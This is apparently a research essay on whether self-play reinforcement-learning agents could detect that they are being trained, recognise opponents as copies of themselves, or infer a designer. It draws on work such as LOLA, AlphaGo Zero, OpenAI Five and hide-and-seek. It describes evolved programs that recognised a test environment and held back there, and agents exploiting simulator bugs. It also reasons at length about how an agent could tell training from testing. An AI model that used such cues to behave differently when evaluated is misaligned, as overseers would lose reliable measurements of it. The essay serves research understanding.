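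AdA's developers also had 100 people play 30 of its tasks, with the same resets and a display of how many attempts remained. The experimenters couldn't erase a person's memory between blocks, so each player got only one block of each task. The people and the agent saw much the same resets, but only the people had experience outside the game to compare them with. They presumably knew throughout that they were in a study, because they already knew what studies were.

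An agent that correctly ruled out a natural cycle as the explanation for its resets could still be in a tournament rather than in training. Training changes the player between games as a result of how it played, and the agent can't tell from resets alone whether that is happening.

### The absent-minded driver

Most self-play agents don't remember earlier episodes, so an agent facing an empty board could be in its tenth game or its ten-millionth. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) study a small version of this problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. In their example, a man is about to drive home from a bar at night. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area (worth 0 to him), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he misses both he must sleep in a motel (worth 1). The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't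 remember whether he has already passed the other.

In game-theoretic terms, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, the driver lacks perfect recall because he doesn't remember his own past actions. The two exits belong to one information set, a group of situations that a player can't tell apart. The driver can't plan to take only the second exit, because any instruction he gives himself applies to both.

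If he must choose between always turning off and always driving on, he should drive on, since this gets him 1 instead of 0. But suppose that when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off now seems worth 2 on average, so he wants to abandon his plan. Yet he has learned nothing new, since he already knew at the bar that he would come to an exit.

He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected result is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Aumann, Hart and Motty Perry argued in the same year that the renewed temptation to change plans rests on a mistake. The driver controls only the exit he is at now, and should assume that he follows the plan at the other one. In three trips he reaches the first exit three times and the second twice on average,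 so the chance that he is at the first is 3/5. Turning off is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to change his plan.

A forgetful self-play agent is in a similar position, since all of its opening moves belong to one information set. If it knew that training would last 2,500 games and had no clue which one it was playing, it could reasonably give each a probability of 1/2,500, which would be a self-locating belief.

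However, the driver can wonder which exit he is at because he knows that there are two and that he forgets. The agent doesn't have this kind of knowledge. Forgetting does not give it the idea that there are other games, and without that idea it cannot be uncertain about which one it is in.

The agent has one advantage over the driver, who is equally skilled at both exits. The agent's policy changes over training, so its own play is a clue to how far training has progressed, as the random-looking moves were for the StarCraft agents. If it knew that it was in a long course of training, it could take clumsy play as a sign that it was still near the start.

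### Cooperating with a later self

Some learners behave as if they took later episodes into account. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Training uses only the current round's reward, so each round works like an episode of one move. An agent that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect.

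| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

With the basic training rule, agents almost always learned to defect. The next experiments added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and slightly changes how fast each one learns. In large populations, agents then often learned to cooperate, even though the reward was unchanged and each agent's own learning still ignored the future.

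Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that population-based training selects among learners after they have had time to benefit from their own earlier cooperation. The second is that it can exploit a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so tends to have a higher reward when selection happens.

A test of the second explanation used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, without any population. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would have an average reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Its estimate for cooperation can then equal or exceed its estimate for defection. In three of five runs,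 the agents went on cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the game so that a different learner benefits from each cooperative move. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic rule, except in some small populations, where it still reached 20%. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made the system shift its users' interests faster and further, and context swapping did not work well there.

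In the experiments with population-based training, an agent's whole policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. It has no observations and no memory, so it can't represent rounds, resets or a later self. Cooperation may look like an investment in the agent's future self, but any looking ahead happens in the procedure that decides which numbers to keep. Similarly, an annual plant drops seeds that will survive a winter it never experiences, without knowing anything about winter.

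A more capable agent might cooperate because it understands that there will be another round, but its cooperation alone would not show this. A better test would give the agent a countdown of the remaining rounds and check whether it stops cooperating in the last one. The test would also have to include situations that the agent never met in training, because an agent can learn to react to a countdown without understanding it, as the diving robot shows.

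## Change across episodes as evidence of learning

Suppose the tic-tac-toe agent, unlike most self-play agents, remembers earlier games. The change it is most likely to notice is in its opponent's play.

To each player, the other player is part of the environment. When X takes a corner, the position X sees next depends on O's reply. Early in training O replies more or less at random, so it takes the center about one time in eight. Later it takes the center almost every time. In symbols, the chance that X next faces position *s*′ after making move *a* in position *s* is

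*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ *π*(*b* | *s*, *a*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

The sum runs over O's possible replies *b*, *π* is O's policy, and the last factor comes from the rules of the game. The rules stay fixed, but training changes *π*, so the probabilities of what follows the same move in the same position change too. This makes an environment with learning opponents nonstationary.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes training as a chain of policy pairs. The games each pair plays shape the next pair, so a player's moves now affect how its opponent will play later.

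Change across episodes doesn't by itself show that an agent is learning, because an environment can change for other reasons. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) classifies algorithms by how they cope with nonstationarity, but leaves out settings such as news recommendation, where the environment changes without another active agent.

### When both sides change together

Zhang and colleagues present self-play as a way to ease the problem of nonstationarity and make learning more stable. This stability makes it harder for an agent to find out that it is learning.

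A network that always plays against its current self can't learn from its results that it has improved. In every game one side's reward is the negative of the other's, so the average over both sides is exactly zero, in the first game and in the millionth. The network's success at predicting O doesn't help much either. If it predicts O by working out what it would do in O's place, its way of predicting changes along with its way of playing, and the predictions continue to match the moves.

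When an agent and its opponent improve at the same rate, neither gains an advantage over the other, but the agent could still detect the change from a record of their moves. In tic-tac-toe, about 13% of games end in a draw when both sides play at random, and all of them do when both play perfectly. An agent that remembered its earlier games could tell from the rise in draws that something had changed.

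*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play, starting from random moves. After three hours of training, it mostly tried to capture stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 70 hours, its games were balanced and involved several battles at once. An agent that remembered only who won each game would have missed this change in how it played.

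How play changes across episodes also depends on when the training program starts using new weights. In AlphaGo Zero, the best version so far, rather than the network being trained, produced the training games by playing against itself in batches of 25,000. After every 1,000 training steps, the program tested the newest version against the best one over 400 games and replaced the best one only if the new version won more than 55% of them. Both sides in the training games therefore used the same weights for thousands of games before switching to new ones together, and different versions played each other only in the tests. AlphaZero, the successor described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped the test and always played with the latest weights, so its play changed in many small steps.

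### Playing against an older self

Games against snapshots are not symmetric, because the agent has changed since each snapshot was taken. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest self and 20% against past versions. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that they included past versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against other opponents.

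The program added the current policy to the pool of past versions every ten iterations and gave each version a score. A version's score fell whenever the current agent beat it, and the program chose low-scoring versions as opponents less often. When the agent was improving quickly, it soon stopped meeting its older versions, so it had the fewest very old opponents to compare itself with when it was changing fastest. When progress slowed, it met a wider range of past versions.

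Other ways of choosing opponents give an agent a different picture of its past. Hernandez (2022), in *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack*, found that the sequence of opponents greatly affects how an agent learns, and proved that drawing evenly from all past versions favors the early ones, because they have been in the pool longer. An agent trained this way would mostly remember playing its early, weaker versions. For example, if a program adds one version per round and then draws one at random, over 100 rounds it will draw the first version about five times on average and the last about 0.01 times.

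An older self is usually weaker, but not always. Zhang and colleagues point to games like rock-paper-scissors, in which strategies beat each other in a circle. A player that has moved from rock to paper to scissors has changed a good deal without getting better, and it will lose to its rock-playing snapshot.

OpenAI Five even changed during its games. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, but the training games ran at about half speed, so they took about 90. The program fetched new weights roughly once a minute, so the network could go through some 90 versions in a single game without losing its short-term memory. In principle, an agent could then notice a change in itself without remembering anything across a reset. But 90 minutes is about 1/3,000 of the 180 days that OpenAI Five trained, so the differences were probably far too small to notice.

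### From a learning opponent to a learning self

An agent that has recognized its copy and seen it improve could reason as follows. The argument and the cases that test it are original to this discussion.

1. My opponent learns.
2. My opponent is me.
3. Therefore, I learn.

Copy recognition provides the second premise, that the opponent "is me", which doesn't by itself imply any change. The argument works if this premise holds for the whole period in which the opponent changes. One rule then chooses both players' moves at every point, so any change to O's rule is also a change to X's.

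With a frozen snapshot, the first premise is false. The conclusion is still true, but the agent can't reach it this way. Worse, if the program draws a different snapshot for each game, the agent may see its opponent improve, decline and improve again, and mistake several fixed players for one that is learning. A fixed opponent supports a better argument, which doesn't require the agent to recognize a copy of itself. If the opponent has stayed the same and the agent beats it more often than before, the agent has changed. But the agent would need some reason to think that the opponent had stayed the same.

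A separately trained twin causes a different problem. Two networks that start with the same weights and then learn from different games may play so similarly for a while that each takes the other for itself. If engineers then stop training one of them, it will see its opponent learning, believe that the opponent is itself, and wrongly conclude that it is still learning. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with roughly this kind of opponent. The experimenters had trained the opponent by self-play, and after each round they replaced it with a version trained for one more step of self-play. The agent therefore faced an opponent that was learning from games the agent had not played.

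*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways agents can become alike. They may share a creation process, as copies of one base model do, or independently arrive at similar solutions to a similar task. Either could make two players look identical today, but the argument requires the agent to know that they will keep changing together.

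The third case is an agent that tracks change without any idea of learning. Let *p* be its estimate of how often O blocks a threat. After each threat, it updates the estimate by

*p* ← *p* + *k*(*x* − *p*)

where *x* is 1 if O blocked and 0 if it didn't. With *k* = 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after one block. This rule follows an improving opponent quite well, but it would follow a tiring one or a moody one just as well, because it contains nothing about why O changes. The agent's first premise is really "my opponent's habits drift", and its conclusion is "my habits drift". That gives it the first of the five claims, that it changes over time. To reach the second, that the changes follow from its score, it would have to think that O blocks diagonal threats more often now because it lost games by missing them.

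### Agents built to expect learning opponents

Some researchers do build learning into how an agent deals with its opponent. An ordinary learner treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Write *V*¹ for the total reward that player 1 can expect, given its own weights *θ*¹ and its opponent's weights *θ*². The ordinary rule is

*θ*¹ ← *θ*¹ + *δ* ∇₁*V*¹

where *δ* is a step size and ∇₁ is the direction in which changing player 1's weights raises the reward fastest.

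Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a rule known as LOLA, which improves the reward that player 1 would get after its opponent's next learning step. It assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner with step size *η*, so the opponent's weights will change by Δ*θ*² = *η* ∇₂*V*². To a first approximation, player 1's reward afterward is *V*¹ + (Δ*θ*²)ᵀ ∇₂*V*¹, and the update becomes

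*θ*¹ ← *θ*¹ + *δ* ∇₁*V*¹ + *δη* (∇₂*V*¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*²

The new term multiplies two quantities. One is how much player 1 gains or loses when its opponent's weights change, and the other is how player 1's weights affect what its opponent learns.

A game that Kim and colleagues use for a related purpose illustrates this. Player 1 controls a number *x* and receives *xy*, while player 2 controls a number *y* and receives −*xy*. Suppose *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. An ordinary learner raises *x* because *y* is positive. But player 2 is about to lower *y*, and will lower it faster the larger *x* is. LOLA's extra term here is −*δηx*. With *δ* = 0.1 and *η* = 1, the ordinary rule moves *x* from 2 to 2.1, and LOLA moves it to 1.9.

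In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners came to play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

A LOLA agent need not know that its opponent is learning, despite what the name suggests. As with population-based training, the look-ahead is in the training procedure, and a player can follow tit-for-tat without any concept of learning. When two LOLA learners play each other, as when an agent plays a copy of itself, each agent's update wrongly treats the other as a simpler, ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) sets out to remove this inconsistency.

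Kim and colleagues extended the look-ahead to several learning steps and to both players. Their rule has one term for how the agent's current policy affects its own later learning and another for how it affects its opponent's. The first term is about as close as a formula can come to the thought "I learn", but it too is part of the training rule.

The own-learning term also seems to contribute little, at least in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested the two terms separately. In this game, rules that included the opponent's learning reached cooperation 32–37% of the time, compared with 8% for both the ordinary rule and a rule with only the own-learning term. The paper's explanation is that the own-learning term vanishes at an equilibrium, where neither player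 can gain by changing alone, while the other term need not.

Later work moved some of this awareness from the rule into the agent. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a memory that covers a long series of games. Ordinary learners remember only the current game, and their weights change between games. An agent with the long memory can therefore watch an ordinary learner learn, and these agents used this to steer ordinary learners into cooperating on unfair terms. In a mixed group, they also learned to cooperate with one another without being told which kind of opponent they faced.

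When the researchers removed the ordinary learners from the group, cooperation collapsed into mutual defection. The weights of an agent with the long memory change only after the whole series, so when two such agents meet, neither can see the other's weights change. This is another form of the self-play obstacle, because the agent can see training only in opponents that are not copies of it. It could find evidence for either premise of the argument, but not for both about the same opponent.

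The same paper offers an explanation of why LOLA leads to cooperation. LOLA simulates an ordinary learner that starts from the other player's actual weights. After a few simulated steps, this learner still plays much like the real opponent, which is hard to exploit. After many steps, the simulated learner becomes easy to exploit, so both players try to exploit each other and both do badly.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, study learning within a single episode. Their agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. In half of the episodes the opponent is another learning agent, and in the other half it is a fixed player defined by five probabilities of cooperating. Nothing in the input identifies the opponent, but the agents learn to work out how it plays and adapt before the episode ends.

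Two copies of such an agent could each watch the other adapt, and both premises would then be true of the same opponent. But the conclusion would be about the wrong kind of learning, because the opponent's improvement, like that of the meta-learning agents, would come from short-term memory rather than training.

The agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing or trained them only against other learning agents. The researchers' explanation is that agents have no incentive to learn general ways of adapting to opponents unless they face varied opponents and have to identify them. If that is right, an agent has little reason to identify its opponent in pure self-play, and more reason to do so when it trains against a pool of unlabeled snapshots.

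The theoretical ideal agent in the 2025 paper by Meulemans and colleagues comes closest to accepting the whole argument. It predicts its own actions along with everything it will observe. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including the agent itself, how it learns, and any other learners. It gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and two similar agents make a description shorter because their common part needs describing only once. In a made-up example, the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and an environment containing its copy takes 1,200. Describing them separately takes 2,200 bits, but describing them together could take little more than 1,200. By the same reasoning, one rule that changes both players should be shorter than two rules that happen to change them in the same way, so the agent would favor the hypothesis "we learn together" before it had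 much evidence.

The ideal agent's predictions become accurate as long as the true universe is among its hypotheses. The paper ensures this by having the agent consider every computable universe, which no real agent could do. It also lets the agent remember its entire history. But a game agent may have no hypothesis in which the results of games adjust a rule.

### A worked example

Suppose a tic-tac-toe agent with a long memory divides its games into stretches of 1,000. For each of ten consecutive stretches, it records whether it opened in the top-left corner more or less often than in the stretch before, and it records the same for its opponent. In nine of the ten stretches, both changed in the same direction.

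One hypothesis is that both players keep receiving copies of a single updated policy. Their shifts in how often they pick the corner would then match with probability 0.9, rather than 1, because chance affects each player's choices. The other hypothesis is that the opponent learns separately, and the shifts would then match with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented.

Each match is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable under copying as under separate learning, and the one mismatch is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as probable. The likelihood ratio is therefore

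1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 39.7

If the agent began with odds of 1 to 100 on copying, the odds are now 39.7 to 100. The probability of copying has risen from about 1% to about 28%, but the agent should still consider copying less likely than not.

The agent must already know that its own play changes, or it would have no shifts to compare. The comparison tests whether a single process is changing both players.

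The result depends heavily on which habit the agent tracks. Two separate learners would both come to answer a corner opening by taking the center, because that is the right reply. If separate learners matched on that reply with probability 0.8, the ratio would fall to about 1.4. A preference for the top-left corner is a better habit to track because all four corners are equivalent, so separate learners have no reason to drift toward the same one. But AlphaGo Zero's training program added rotated and reflected copies of each position to the data, which would tend to even out such preferences. The calculation also treats the ten stretches as independent. If both players drifted in one direction throughout, the matches would count for much less.

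A third hypothesis is that the players are twins reacting to the same outside cause. OpenAI Five's training provides a realistic example. The publisher of Dota 2 occasionally released new versions that changed the game's basic mechanics, which would have given players everywhere a reason to change their play at the same time. In tic-tac-toe, the cause could be anything that affects both players' choice of corner. If the twins also match with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio between copying and twins is exactly 1, no matter how many more stretches are observed.

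The probability of copying is then lower than 28%. If the starting odds of the twins, copying and separate learning are 1 to 1 to 100, the twins and copying each end up at about 22%. If the twins start out ten times as probable as copying, copying ends up at about 7%.

To separate these hypotheses, the agent needs observations on which they disagree. The table lists some candidates.

| Observation | One updated policy | Separate learner | Twins with a shared cause |
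|---|---|---|---|
| An opening that happens to win a lot becomes more common afterward | Expected in both players | Expected, mainly in the player that won with it | Not expected |
| The opponent starts using a trick that the agent has used only against others | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Both players change at the same moment, then stay constant for a long time | Expected if the program tests new versions first | Unlikely | Possible |
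| Randomness fades on a schedule, whatever the results | Expected in many training programs | Possible | Possible |
| The opponent plays like the agent's former self for one game | Expected with snapshots | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Shifts that follow reward are the most direct evidence for the second of the five claims. An agent can see who won from the board, even if it never receives the reward as an input. Suppose it picks out ten openings that won unusually often by luck, and eight of them then become more common. If each opening had a 0.8 chance of becoming more common under learning from results and a 0.5 chance under the shared cause, the likelihood ratio is about 7 in favor of learning. The agent could hardly run this test by deliberately losing a game. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from positions sampled from its most recent 500,000 games, so a single game had almost no effect.

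Fading randomness is more ambiguous, because it can come from the training schedule or from the agent becoming surer of its moves, as any player might. Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five a bonus for varied play and lowered it as training went on, and the StarCraft agents' exploration rate fell on a fixed schedule. The effect of such a schedule could be distinguished from growing confidence only if the randomness faded equally in positions where the agent had learned nothing.

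An opponent that goes back to playing as the agent once did is harder to explain as anything but a copy. If a shared cause had made the opponent revert to an old style, the agent should have reverted too. A slower learner on the same path might also resemble the agent's past, but it would trail behind steadily, while an opponent drawn from a pool of the agent's snapshots can be from last week in one game and from the first day in the next.

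## Reward, difficulty and rules as evidence of a designer

An agent could reach the first two of the five claims, that it changes and that the changes follow from its score, by watching how play changes. It would need evidence of a designer to conclude that its world is a bounded artifact and that something outside made it and its world for a purpose. Designers leave traces in the game's reward, difficulty and rules, and in the mistakes they make. Tic-tac-toe has too few parts to show most of these traces, but a simulated game of hide-and-seek shows them well.

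### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders get a reward of +1 while all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers get the opposite. For the first 96 of an episode's 240 time steps, the seekers can't move and no agent gets a reward, so the hiders have time to prepare. All the agents run on the same weights, so each agent's opponents are copies of it in a different role.

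The rewards of +1 and −1 depend only on who can see whom, but the agents still learned to use the objects. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use a ramp to jump into the shelter. Ten million episodes later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

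Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. The researchers call this surfing. It works because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and if it holds on to the box it is standing on, the box moves too. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built the shelter.

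### Inferring the reward

The hide-and-seek agents observe the objects and agents in view, the readings of 30 range sensors, each agent's team and the preparation time left. They don't observe the reward, which only adjusts their weights. An agent would have to infer the reward from what it is inclined to do, as an animal might infer from its taste for sugar that sugar helped its ancestors survive. Either would need the idea that something shaped its inclinations.

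In hide-and-seek, the designers gave a reward of −10 to any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-meter square, to keep the agents in a reasonable space. If nothing else marked the edge, a trained agent would be reluctant to go further, much as many animals are reluctant to approach a cliff. The animals' fear makes sense because falls kill, but nothing in the agent's world would explain its reluctance. An agent that noticed this would have an especially telling clue that something outside its world had shaped what it wants, though the same reluctance would keep it from going past the edge to investigate.

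Most inclinations are less revealing. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward from behavior, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes it as famously underspecified. If the designers doubled every reward, the best behavior would stay the same, and if every reward were zero, all behavior would be equally good.

Designers can even pay an agent for intermediate steps without changing what it ends up doing. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a simulated hand to turn a Rubik's cube to a series of target positions. The hand got 5 for reaching a target and −20 for dropping the cube, and at every step it also got the amount by which it had reduced the distance to the target. If *d*ₜ is the distance after step *t*, the payments for progress over *T* steps add up to

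(*d*₀ − *d*₁) + (*d*₁ − *d*₂) + … + (*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ) = *d*₀ − *d*ₜ, with *t* = *T* at the end.

As long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the distances in between cancel out, and the hand receives the same total reward for progress by any route to the target. These rewards speed up learning, but a hand that has learned the best behavior could not infer from its inclinations that it was ever rewarded for progress.

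An agent that observes its reward can skip this inference. The maze agents of Duan and colleagues received +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for each step, and they saw these numbers as they moved. A capable agent could work out what the numbers depend on and notice that they have no effect in the maze. It might then wonder what they are for, or it might equally take them for a sensation, like the pain of bumping into something.

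### Win or loss, and payment for steps along the way

A reward given only for winning adds little to what the agent can learn from the rules. The rules of tic-tac-toe already separate wins from losses, so an agent that saw +1 after each win would learn only that wins have some value.

The reward in OpenAI Five's training was much more detailed. Berner and colleagues list rewards for many events in a game of Dota 2, with weights that the designers chose. For example, a player who strikes the final blow against an enemy unit gains gold and experience, both of which are rewarded. The designers judged the combined reward too high, so they added −0.16 for the blow itself, lowering the total to about 0.4. They also rescaled rewards over the course of a game, because players grow much more powerful as it goes on and, without rescaling, the agent learned mainly from the later stages.

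An agent that saw this reward item by item would have better evidence of a purpose. Nothing in Dota 2 makes a final blow worth 0.4 rather than 0.56. The −0.16 looks like a correction, which suggests that somebody compared a result with an aim. However, most of the items reflect the designers' beliefs about how to win, and an agent could easily mistake them for what the designers ultimately wanted.

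*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to avoid this mistake. Designers usually have particular training situations in mind when they write a reward, so the proposed agent treats the reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interprets it in light of those situations, and acts cautiously in new ones. But the method assumes that a designer exists, which a game agent would have to discover.

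Detailed rewards can also arise without a designer. Hunger, pain and the pleasure of eating all steer animals through intermediate steps toward having offspring, and nobody chose how much weight each one has.

### Difficulty that follows skill

A chess player who keeps improving but still wins only half her games might suspect that somebody is choosing her opponents. Online games often do this through matchmaking, which rates each player and pairs those with similar ratings.

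In self-play the opponent improves as the agent does, without any matchmaking. An agent that has recognized its copy already knows why its games stay hard, so copy recognition removes a possible reason to suspect a designer. Even an agent that had not recognized its copy could explain the difficulty as the result of an arms race. Baker and colleagues use the term "autocurriculum" for the new challenges that competitors keep creating for one another, and they compare this process to species evolving in response to each other.

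Difficulty is better evidence of a designer when it depends on something other than a competitor. In the robot-hand project, a program varied the simulated physics during training, starting from a single setting based on measurements of the real robot. The program widened the range of settings when the hand succeeded often enough at the edge of the range, and narrowed it when the hand did badly there. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

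A rival may adapt as the agent improves, but gravity doesn't normally depend on the agent's skill. If gravity becomes more variable whenever the agent improves, a natural explanation is that something is tracking the agent's performance. The program's tests would leave an even odder pattern. They repeatedly set one quantity to exactly the highest or lowest value in its range, to measure how well the hand performed there. An agent with a long memory would find that gravity was often exactly at a limit, and that the limit moved in equal steps.

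The hand could not have noticed any of this, because its memory contained nothing useful about the physics at the start of an attempt.

### Worlds with different physics

The designers of the robot hand varied the physics because they could not simulate a real cube accurately. A policy that copes with many simulated cubes is more likely to cope with a real one. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues varied the number of players and boxes, the shapes of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls. When they fixed all of these and removed the interior walls, the agents went through only two stages of strategy instead of six. Designers therefore have strong practical reasons for the variation that leaves this trace.

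The OpenAI researchers tested whether the hand's short-term memory held information about the physics of its environment. They trained a small classifier to predict from this memory whether, for example, the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of an attempt, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. As the hand handled the cube, accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size, but only to 50–60% for its mass. When the researchers wiped the memory mid-attempt, the hand flipped the cube more slowly, then sped up again.

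The policy thus treats the size of the cube as something to find out, which is a small step toward the thought that the world could have been different. This doesn't require a belief that someone sets the size, just as a sailor can check the wind every morning without believing that anyone controls it.

### Flaws in the simulator

Surfing was one of several tricks that surprised the designers of hide-and-seek. Some hiders ran out of the play area, shielding themselves with boxes, and some agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's summary of the project, says that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment.

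An agent can exploit a bug without knowing that it is in a program. Surfing on boxes is a flaw only relative to what the designers intended, and a seeker that has known no other environment has no reason to expect boxes to behave differently.

Much simpler systems exploit flaws too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from research in which programs copy themselves with variations and a selection process keeps the more successful ones. In one experiment, small neural networks had to learn which objects were edible, and the researchers happened to present food and poison in strict alternation. The evolved networks had almost no connections. They ignored most of what they could see and did the opposite of whatever their last reward suggested.

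Another case looks even more like awareness of an experiment. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates later rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The programs only had to respond to certain inputs to do this, and didn't need to know about the test.

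A flaw could still be evidence of a designer to an agent whose simple theory of its world fails in a few places. In the robot-hand simulation, for instance, the solid pieces of the cube can sink slightly into each other under force. This would puzzle an agent that had concluded that solid things never overlap, but it would have reason to look for a better theory before suspecting a programmer. When astronomers found that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's laws, some searched for an unseen planet, and Einstein eventually explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

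### What the rules of Go could reveal

Even a flawless game may carry information about the people who made it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this about abstract tasks in *Thoughts on Human Models*, and the point applies especially to puzzles that designers have adapted from more human problems. They cite *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, in which Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) study how an environment where people have been acting already contains information about what they want. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it.

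The rules of Go could carry only a little information about their designer. As a rough guess, a compressed program that enforces them might take a few thousand bits, and the rules can't carry more information about anyone than the number of bits needed to state them. Many of those bits would specify rules such as taking turns and capturing surrounded stones, which very different designers might also have chosen. The board's size carries about 5 bits if every size from 1 to 32 was equally likely.

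The most revealing rule may be komi, the points that White receives as compensation for moving second. A common value is 7.5. A strong agent could discover that this number nearly cancels Black's advantage and that the half point prevents ties. A number that does both is evidence that somebody wanted close games with a winner. Go organizations did in fact raise komi over the years as results showed that Black was still winning too often. But an agent would reach this conclusion only if it already wondered why the rules are as they are, rather than taking 7.5 as a given.

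The robot hand's simulated world contains far more information about its makers than Go does. Gravity starts at Earth's value, the hand is shaped like a person's, and the cube is a size that such a hand can hold. Someone who found this simulation without knowing where it came from could learn a good deal about its makers' bodies and planet. The lack of such clues in Go fits the choice of a Go program as an example of AI without human models.

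### Design without a designer

People have wrongly inferred a designer from their own apparent design. *Teleonomy* summarizes the theologian William Paley's argument that well-designed things in nature imply an intelligent maker, just as a watch does. Paley thought that no other cause could produce them. Darwin showed that natural selection can produce the appearance of design by itself, if organisms differ in ways that they inherit and some differences help in the struggle for life. *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* (2007) credits him with completing the Copernican Revolution by extending natural law to living things.

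Darwin published this in 1859. By then people had bred animals for thousands of years, and they had fossils, dissections, a great many species to compare, and books that pooled what they knew. A game agent has one small world and may have no memory of yesterday. It might reason much better than any naturalist, but it would still lack the kind of evidence Darwin had.

If the agent arrived at a version of Darwin's idea, that it has its inclinations because they used to win, it would be right, but it would be wrong to conclude that it had no designer. Its skill could have arisen with or without one, just as a horse's speed could come from breeders or from wolves catching the slower horses. Traits that don't help an animal in its own world, such as a fancy pigeon's elaborate feathers, are better evidence of a breeder. The hide-and-seek agents' reluctance to cross an unmarked line is a trait of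 this kind.

### Signs of a simulated universe

Physicists have also considered how the inhabitants of a simulation might discover that they are in one. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, start from a method for calculating the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The method replaces continuous space with a grid of points, on which moving along an axis differs from moving diagonally. The difference is negligible for slow particles but grows as their energy approaches a maximum set by the grid's spacing.

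If our universe runs on such a grid, the highest-energy cosmic rays might arrive in a pattern that reflects the grid's cubic structure. Beane and colleagues calculate from the energies already observed that the grid spacing can be at most about 10⁻¹² femtometers, roughly a trillionth of the size of a proton.

The test assumes that the simulators use early, crude versions of methods like ours. Beane and colleagues acknowledge that better methods would hide many of the signs, and that something other than a grid could cause a preferred direction. They still think simulators with finite resources could never rule out discovery completely. Marginal Revolution's *Could we detect it if we are living in a simulation?* (2020) excerpts an article in which Davoudi says telescopes had not yet found any such deviation. According to the article, finding one would not prove that we live in a simulation,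 because base reality might have similar properties.

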